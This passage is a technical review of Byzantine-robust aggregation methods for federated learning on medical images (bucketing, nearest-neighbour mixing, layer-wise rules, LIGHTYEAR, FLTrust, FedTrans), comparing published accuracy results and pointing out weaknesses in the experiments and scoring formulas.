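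The theorem requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where c describes the quality of the rule. If one client in five is corrupted and c is 1, the honest gradients may deviate from their average by at most about 29% of its length. Clients that hold different classes would probably far exceed this limit. According to the paper, one can choose a smaller B² by also allowing some constant dissimilarity ζ², but that brings back the error that no rule can remove.

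In their experiment, they widened a small convolutional network for MNIST and trained it with 20 clients, three of them corrupted. The wider versions reached a lower training loss and had a smaller measured B². This limited evidence agrees with Jian and Liu's finding that width reduces the harm from differing data, and suggests that width also helps indirectly against corruption by making honest clients easier to recognise.

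### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Divide them into groups of s, called buckets, and average each bucket.
3. Apply the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging s updates divides their variance by s. If the updates 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 are randomly grouped into buckets of two, one update is left in a bucket by itself. The median of the three bucket averages is 0.5 in eight of the ten equally likely arrangements of the two ones, and 0 in the other two. The median never equals the correct mean of 0.4 in a single round, but it averages 0.4 over many rounds.

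The disadvantage of bucketing is that one corrupted update spoils its whole bucket. If five of 25 clients (20%) are corrupted, they can spoil five of 13 buckets (38%) when buckets hold two updates, and five of nine, a majority, when buckets hold three. The bucket size therefore can't safely exceed n/(2f), where n is the number of clients and f is the number corrupted. With two corrupted hospitals among five, the limit is 1.25, which rules out bucketing.

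Karimireddy and colleagues found that bucketing with s = 2 improved all the rules that had failed on MNIST. The geometric median's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.3% without corrupted clients and from 78.9% to 91.2% under the mimic attack. The coordinate-wise median rose to 95.6% without corrupted clients and 78.6% under the attack. Krum reached 93.3% without corrupted clients but only 53.2% under the attack, probably because it still keeps only one bucket. They also found that when a few of 20 clients had flipped labels, Krum without bucketing almost always selected a corrupted client.

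Bucketing reduces the differences between clients but not the noise from small batches within each client. To reduce that noise, clients send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. With the usual setting of 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Combined with a suitable aggregation rule, momentum brings the remaining error down to order δζ², the same order as the lower bound.

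### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces variance only on average over the random shuffles. In an unlucky round, similar clients land in the same bucket. If the updates are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the buckets are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the bucket averages differ as much as the updates did. The corrupted clients may also land in separate buckets, where they corrupt as many averages as possible. An attacker has its best opportunities in these few rounds.

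Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, then applies a robust rule to these averages. For updates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 with f = 1, each 0 becomes 0.25 and each 1 becomes 0.5. The median rises from 0 to 0.25, closer to the mean of 0.4. With f = 2, the median must stay at 0 because both 1s could be corrupted.

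Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The guarantee for a median improves only when corrupted clients are rare. With one corrupted client in 100, the guaranteed value falls from 4.08 to 0.41, but with one in ten, it rises slightly, from 5.06 to 5.39.

The experiments gave better results than this formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them corrupted, and a Dirichlet α of 0.1. They tried five attacks, including label flipping and mimicry. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that lowered it most. Without corrupted clients, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

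| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

For a median with four of the 17 clients corrupted, mixing raises the guaranteed κ from 8.3 to 23. Accuracy still improved greatly in this test, so the theorem doesn't explain the gain.

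Mixing was not the best option under every attack. The A Little Is Enough attack estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter and sends a value slightly to one side of the mean. Under this attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone, 81.3% with mixing and 39.8% with bucketing. Under sign reversal, it did better with bucketing (91.3%) than with mixing (86.3%). Mixing is still useful when the server can't predict the attack, because none of its results were disastrous.

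The comparison has two weaknesses. Each accuracy is the highest reached during 800 training steps, but a server without test data could not detect when to stop. The comparison also leaves out centred clipping, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend.

On CIFAR-10, with two of 17 clients corrupted and a Dirichlet α of 1, the A Little Is Enough attack reduced the accuracy of both medians with bucketing to about 10%, no better than guessing. The same rules were much more accurate with mixing. At α = 10, where the clients' data are similar, all rules with mixing improved, but the coordinate-wise median with bucketing remained at 10%.

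These results are from 2023 and earlier, and all the networks were small, so the stronger protection on MNIST may not hold for larger networks or newer attacks. The attacks in *XFED* (2026) succeeded against robust rules. Konstantin and colleagues also included Krum in their 2026 tests on FEMNIST and Camelyon17.

### The effect of parameter count

The distance between an update and the mean grows as √d, where d is the number of parameters, as does the length of Gaussian noise. An update that deviates by one standard deviation in every parameter is about 656 standard deviations from the mean in a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, and about 2,646 in a network with 7 million, roughly the size of DenseNet121.

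Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, use this to criticise the standard rules. If honest updates have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can all be wrong by order σ√(δd). With a tenth of the clients corrupted, √(δd) is 208 for the small network and 837 for the large one. The coefficients of Allouah and colleagues don't contain d, but their results agree with this because they multiply κ by the total variance of the honest updates, which grows with d.

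If parameters have the same typical size, the length of the parameter vector also grows as √d, so the relative perturbation stays the same as the network grows.

Methods from high-dimensional statistics can remove the factor √d from the effect of corruption. One method, filtering, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats this until no direction stands out. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods performed best or close to best under five attacks on two datasets. However, the basic version of filtering takes computing time of order d³, which is about 3 × 10²⁰ when d is 7 million. Zhu and colleagues say that faster solvers could reduce this to order nd. Their theory also assumes IID clients. With label skew, the direction of greatest variation might be what separates two unusual hospitals from the rest,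 and filtering would then remove those hospitals' updates.

### Why one distance can miss a damaged layer

Parameter count also affects how well a corrupted client can hide a change in a few sensitive parameters. DenseNet121's last layer has only 2,050 parameters when it distinguishes two classes. Suppose honest updates vary independently by one standard deviation in every parameter, and a corrupted client shifts all 2,050 by ten standard deviations. By itself, this shift has a length of 453. The table compares the shift's effect in DenseNet121 with its effect in a small network whose last layer is the same size. All lengths are in standard deviations.

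| | 431,000 parameters | 7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of an honest update from the mean | 656 | 2,646 |
| Distance after the shift in the last layer | 797 | 2,684 |
| Increase | 21% | 1.5% |

If honest updates varied independently by the same amount in every parameter, their lengths would be almost identical, and even a 1.5% difference would be detectable. Real clients have different amounts of data and take different numbers of steps, so their updates vary more in length. A threshold loose enough to allow this variation will miss the shift in the large network, even though the last layer is among the most sensitive to errors.

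An attacker who can estimate the honest mean can do better by shifting only the last layer and sending the mean for all other parameters. In the large network, the corrupted update is then about 2,684 from each honest update, while two honest updates are about 3,742 apart. Krum selects the corrupted update because it is the closest to all the others. It would continue to do so until the shift reached about 58 standard deviations per parameter in the large network, or about 14.5 in the small one. The attacker can shift the last layer four times as far in the large network because that network has about 16 times as many parameters in which honest clients can differ.

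The distance between two updates can also depend too heavily on some parameters. Batch normalisation's stored variances may be much larger than the weights, so even modest differences in them can dominate the total. These stored values may differ considerably between hospitals that use different scanners. A rule that compares whole updates might then reject a hospital's update because of its scanner and overlook damaged weights elsewhere.

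### Layer-wise and split-vector rules

A layer-wise rule applies Krum, the geometric median or centred clipping to each layer separately. In the last layer, honest updates typically lie about 45 standard deviations from the mean, since √2,050 ≈ 45. A shift of length 453 is ten times as large, so it is easy to detect. Layer-wise Krum would stop selecting the attacker's version of the layer once the shift exceeded about one standard deviation per parameter, however large the rest of the network was.

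Centred clipping with a separate τ for each layer prevents an attacker from putting its whole allowed deviation into one layer. With a single τ of 2,646 for the large network, a corrupted client can put a deviation of that length entirely into the last layer. That is 58 standard deviations per parameter, or 5.8 after averaging over ten clients. If each layer has its own τ in proportion to the square root of its size, the total allowed deviation is unchanged, but the last layer's limit is 45, which is 0.1 standard deviations per parameter after averaging.

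A split-vector rule cuts the list of parameters into pieces of equal length without regard to layers. If the server cuts the large network into 100 pieces of 70,000 parameters and the whole last layer falls in one piece, Krum's limit drops from 58 standard deviations to 5.8. With 100 pieces in the small network, it drops to about 1.5. Fixing the size of the pieces, rather than their number, would protect both networks equally. Layer-wise rules work better when layers differ in sensitivity or scale, because a corrupted change to a small, sensitive layer can still go undetected in a large piece.

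Splitting doesn't help against an attack that spreads small changes over all parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments use A Little Is Enough with a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. In the large network, this shift has a length of 661, a quarter of the typical honest deviation. In the last layer alone, its length is 11, also about a quarter of the typical honest deviation of 45. By either measure, the corrupted update deviates less than a typical honest one. Splitting also doesn't change the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because they already treat each parameter separately.

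Splitting updates by layer also has drawbacks. Layer-wise Krum may combine a first layer from one hospital with a last layer from another, although the two layers never trained together. More comparisons also create more chances to reject honest clients' layers. If a test wrongly rejects an honest client's layer 1% of the time and the errors are independent, an honest client has at least one of its 121 layers rejected in 70% of rounds. Other hospitals can also outvote an unusual one in a single layer, just as they can in the whole network. With label skew, this would probably happen most often in the classifier, where honest clients differ strongly.

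Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on the attack and on how the honest updates vary, which the calculation simplifies. An experiment could test this by applying the same rule to whole updates, to individual layers and to fixed-size pieces, in a small and a large network trained on the same data. It would need one attack on a single layer, one spread over all layers, and a run with only honest clients to measure how much useful learning each version discards.

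## Aggregation rules that test what an update predicts

Krum, the medians and similar rules compare the parameters that clients send. Other rules run the clients' models on data and compare the outputs. Researchers call this function-space comparison because it treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and at one hospital x₁ is typically 10 and x₂ is typically 0.1. Adding 0.1 to w₁ changes the prediction by 1, but adding 0.1 to w₂ changes it by only 0.01. At a hospital where x₁ is small and x₂ is large, changing w₂ has the larger effect. Both changes are the same size, so a server can't determine from the parameters alone which does more harm, or at which hospital.

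In a network, a small parameter change δ alters the output for input x by about J(x)·δ, where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The effect depends on the length and direction of δ and on the input. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, may change the parameters a lot without changing any prediction.

Distance is even less informative across models of different sensitivity. In the noise test described earlier, the two-layer network tolerated noise 50% as large as its parameters, while noise of only 1.5% disturbed DenseNet121, though the data and training also differed. A server that rejected every update more than 10% away from the others would have rejected the harmless noise and accepted the harmful noise. A limit on how many predictions may change would mean the same thing for both networks.

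### One round of LIGHTYEAR

LIGHTYEAR, the method that Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay proposed in 2025, puts this test in the hands of the clients. It has no server, and each client ends up with its own model. A round has five steps:

1. Each client i trains its model on its own data.
2. It sends the trained parameters directly to every other client.
3. It runs each model it receives on its own validation data, which it keeps apart from its training data, and computes an agreement score Aᵢⱼ between its own model and client j's.
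4. It keeps the models whose score is at least a threshold τ.
5. It moves its previous aggregated model θ̄ᵢ part of the way towards the average of the models it kept:

θ̄ᵢ ← θ̄ᵢ + 0.95ᵗ · average of (θⱼ − θ̄ᵢ)

Here t is the round number. Without the factor 0.95ᵗ, the last step would be equally weighted FedAvg over the selected models. With it, the client moves 54% of the way to their average in round 12 and 5% in round 60. An update that passes the test late in training therefore has little effect, whether it is faulty or good.

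Because each client uses its own model as the reference, the method doesn't need a majority of honest clients.

### The 2025 score: accuracy, calibration and entropy

The first version of the score is the mean of three terms. One term compares the two models' accuracy. Another is 1 minus the difference in their calibration errors, where calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The last is 1 minus the average difference in the entropy of their predictions. Entropy is −Σ p·ln p over the predicted class probabilities p, and it is zero when a model is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability.

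The published formula for the accuracy term is probably a misprint. It subtracts the other model's accuracy from the client's own, so a less accurate model gets a higher score. Two identical models would score 0 on this term and 0.67 overall, which is below the 0.75 threshold used on FEMNIST. The intended term was presumably 1 minus the absolute difference between the two accuracies, and the examples below assume this.

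Suppose a hospital's tumour classifier is 95% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.03 and an average entropy of 0.15. Another client sends a useless model that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image. Its calibration is perfect because its accuracy is also 50%. The terms for accuracy, calibration and entropy are 0.55, 0.97 and 0.46, and their mean of 0.66 passes the threshold of 0.6 used on Camelyon17. The same kind of model would fail clearly on FEMNIST, because entropy can reach 4.13 with 62 classes but only 0.69 with two.

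### The 2026 score: final-layer kernels

In 2026 Konstantin and colleagues replaced this score, arguing that the performance of models that are still training may not be informative. The new score uses the neural tangent kernel, which appeared earlier in the theory of wide networks. To save computation, they include only the parameters of the final layer. For validation examples a and b and a model with C outputs, the entry is

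K_ab = (1/C) · ⟨J(x_a), J(x_b)⟩

where J now contains only the gradients with respect to the final layer. The client computes this matrix for its own model and for the other client's, centres both so that their rows and columns average zero, and scales them to the same overall size. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Unlike the 2025 score, it requires no labels.

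The restriction to the final layer has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. A typical final layer computes the class scores Wz + b from the features z that the earlier layers produce. The gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is simply z, so

K_ab = z_a · z_b

plus a constant that the centring removes. W has dropped out. The score therefore compares the models' features, and tells a client nothing about how the final layer turns them into predictions.

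If a client trained correctly but reversed the signs of its final layer, its two-class model would give the wrong answer wherever it used to give the right one, yet the client's score would not change. With two classes, this is true even if the formula uses probabilities instead of class scores. The 2025 score would detect this fault. For the hospital above, its terms would be about 0.10, 0.13 and 1, with a mean of 0.41. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because every corruption in them affected all layers.

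Ignoring the classifier may also make the 2026 score less likely to reject an honest client only because its data contains different classes, since label skew mainly damages the classifier.

### Results on five datasets

The table gives mean accuracy on Camelyon17, in per cent, with one to four corrupted hospitals out of five.

| Corruption | Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | LIGHTYEAR, 2025 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
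| Noise | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 77.7 |
| Noise | Krum | 80.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| Sign reversal | LIGHTYEAR, 2025 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| Sign reversal | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Sign reversal | Krum | 80.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| Random weights | LIGHTYEAR, 2025 | 82.4 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Random weights | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 90.9 | 94.1 |
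| Random weights | Krum | 80.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| Changing | LIGHTYEAR, 2025 | 87.5 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Changing | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Changing | Krum | 61.7 | 63.6 | 61.8 | 50.1 |

Both versions of LIGHTYEAR beat Krum in every column, and under noise no other method exceeded 73.8%. The 2026 score did better than the 2025 score in 13 of 16 cases, but it did much worse with three or four noisy hospitals. Noise of 1.5% may change the features too little for the 2026 score to detect.

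A failure at one hospital may not show in the means. With three sign-reversing hospitals, the 2025 version had a standard deviation of 19.0 points. If this is the spread across hospitals, the figures are consistent with four hospitals at 97.3% and one at 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

On FEMNIST with one noisy client, Krum reached 68.6% accuracy, FedAvg 86.0% and both versions of LIGHTYEAR about 91%. Choosing a single model, as Krum does, lowered accuracy more here than the noise did. With seven noisy clients out of eight, FedAvg fell to 31.2% but Krum reached 70.1%. Independent noise makes corrupted models differ even more from one another than from the uncorrupted one, so they don't form a cluster from which Krum would select.

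Konstantin and colleagues conclude that LIGHTYEAR consistently outperforms the alternatives, but their own results on medical image segmentation don't support this when few clients are corrupted. AFA, ASMR and CFL are rules that run on a server and compare parameters. These are the Dice scores, in per cent, with one to four sign-reversing clients out of five:

| Data | Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
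| Ultrasound | AFA | 85.4 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ultrasound | ASMR | 85.8 | 84.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ultrasound | CFL | 86.6 | 83.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ultrasound | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| X-ray | AFA | 86.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| X-ray | ASMR | 86.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| X-ray | CFL | 87.0 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| X-ray | LIGHTYEAR, 2026 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 81.4 |

When most clients were honest, all three server rules did slightly better than LIGHTYEAR. When most were corrupted, the server rules failed completely, while LIGHTYEAR's performance hardly changed. LIGHTYEAR's main advantage on these tasks is that it still works with a corrupted majority, which may be unlikely among five hospitals that know one another.

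### Krum's identical figures

Krum's Camelyon17 results and their standard deviations are the same to the first decimal place under noise, sign reversal and random weights, and neither paper explains why.

It is unlikely that, in runs with the same random seed, Krum selected the same honest hospital's model in every round, so that the corrupted models never had any influence. If it had, it should have scored 80.2% with one hospital whose corruption changed from round to round, but it scored 61.7%. Krum would also normally pick one of four sign-reversed models over the single honest model, because reversing their signs leaves them as close to one another as before. On FEMNIST, Krum's results differ between corruptions even where its performance is equally good.

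It seems more likely that one set of results ended up in all three tables by mistake, though only the original logs could confirm this. Until they are checked, Krum's 80.2% is weak evidence of how Krum performs on these data and how well DenseNet121 can do with one noisy hospital.

### Does LIGHTYEAR gain from the other clients?

With four of five hospitals corrupted, the honest hospital receives no sound models, and each of the others receives only one. If LIGHTYEAR filters perfectly, the hospitals train almost alone. Yet the 2025 version reached 93.5% under noise here, more than the 84.8% it reached with two noisy hospitals. A hospital training only on its own data might therefore do as well on Camelyon17. Neither paper reports such a run, so we can't tell how much of LIGHTYEAR's accuracy comes from collaboration.

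The papers also favour personalised methods by testing each client's model on that client's own data, where a model adapted to one hospital's scanner has an advantage over a single model for all five. Ditto also gives each client its own model but never exceeded 65% under noise on Camelyon17, so personalisation alone was not enough. A hospital that did not take part in training would have to choose among five models, and the results don't show how well any of them would work there.

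### What direct exchange costs

With n clients, FedAvg sends 2n models per round, n to the server and n back, while direct exchange sends n(n − 1). A copy of DenseNet121 is about 28 megabytes, so five hospitals would send 0.56 gigabytes per round by direct exchange and 0.28 by FedAvg. With a hundred clients, the totals would be 277 and 5.6 gigabytes. Direct exchange also requires each client to run every model it receives on its validation data. Konstantin and colleagues consider the extra communication and computation acceptable in medical imaging, where there are few clients and reliability matters most.

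Removing the server also removes a single point of failure, but every client then sees every other client's individual model, and a malicious client can send different models to different recipients. The same test could be run with a server that forwards the models to the clients for scoring.

The method also depends on each client's validation data. If a client's labels are systematically wrong, models that repeat those errors will do better on the 2025 score for that client, and small validation sets make any score noisy. In the X-ray test, each client had only 40 images for training, validation and testing combined.

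Even with good validation data, a client may reject honest updates that would have helped it. Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can score low when clients' data differ greatly, so they chose a cautious threshold of 0.6. They support this choice with a plot of the scores from the same experiments, which a hospital that doesn't know what faults to expect would not have.

### Trusted data at the server

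A server can also make use of data if it has a small set it trusts. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server 100 clean examples, the root dataset. In every round the server trains on them, starting from the shared model, and obtains an update Δ₀ of its own. Each client's update Δₖ then gets the trust score

tₖ = max(0, cosine of the angle between Δₖ and Δ₀)

The server rescales every update to the length of Δ₀, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer one. It then averages the updates using their trust scores as weights, and an update that points away from Δ₀ gets no weight.

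This method still compares parameters, because the server uses its data only to find a trustworthy direction, but it worked well in tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew and 20 of 100 clients malicious. The last column shows the worst result under four attacks that aim to lower accuracy, including one designed against FLTrust.

| Rule | No attack | Worst attack |
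|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84 | 10 |
| Krum | 46 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 28 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75 | 18 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 80 |

Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the root dataset alone, a baseline that is missing for LIGHTYEAR. Its error on MNIST with skewed labels was 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients clearly contributed.

Clients took only one local step per round in these tests, so client drift could not occur. The root data must also resemble the clients' combined data, and 100 images from one scanner might not represent five hospitals. The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its guarantee is weak for large networks because the error bound grows with √(d/m) for d parameters and m root examples. With 7 million parameters and 100 examples, one factor in the bound is about 500 times the gradient's noise level.

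*FedTrans* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests predictions at the server with 200 labelled examples. The server records whether each client's model is more accurate on these examples than that round's average. It also uses the examples to train imitation clients, some with correct labels and some with false ones, and then trains a small classifier on the imitation clients' final-layer weights to recognise bad clients. A statistical model combines both signals over many rounds, giving less weight to rounds that seem uninformative.

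The FedTrans experiments used CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet α of 0.5 and faulty data at 30 of 100 clients. When each faulty client had one of several kinds of wrong labels, FedTrans reached 76.3% accuracy and FedAvg 66.4%. Using either signal alone was less accurate. In another test, with 60% of clients faulty, including some of the less useful clients gave better results than excluding them all, which suggests that a strict threshold can waste useful data. The faulty clients trained normally on bad data, so the results don't cover noise or sign reversal in the update itself.

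Testing predictions can miss problems that appear only on inputs missing from the validation data. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally except on images containing a certain pattern, which it gives the label the attacker chose. When Cao and colleagues tried this against FedAvg on MNIST with skewed labels, the model misclassified only 2% of ordinary images but gave the attacker's label every time the pattern appeared, so an accuracy test on clean images would have missed the attack. FLTrust kept the attack's success rate to 3% or less on all six datasets. *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, 2024) uses a small validation set differently, to estimate the largest change that honest training could make to the shared model. The server then filters out clients whose updates exceed that estimate, which stopped backdoors even when 40% of the updates were malicious.

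All these results come from the methods' own developers. The LIGHTYEAR papers don't compare the method with FLTrust or FedTrans, so they don't show whether exchanging every model directly protects hospitals better than keeping a few hundred trusted images on a server.
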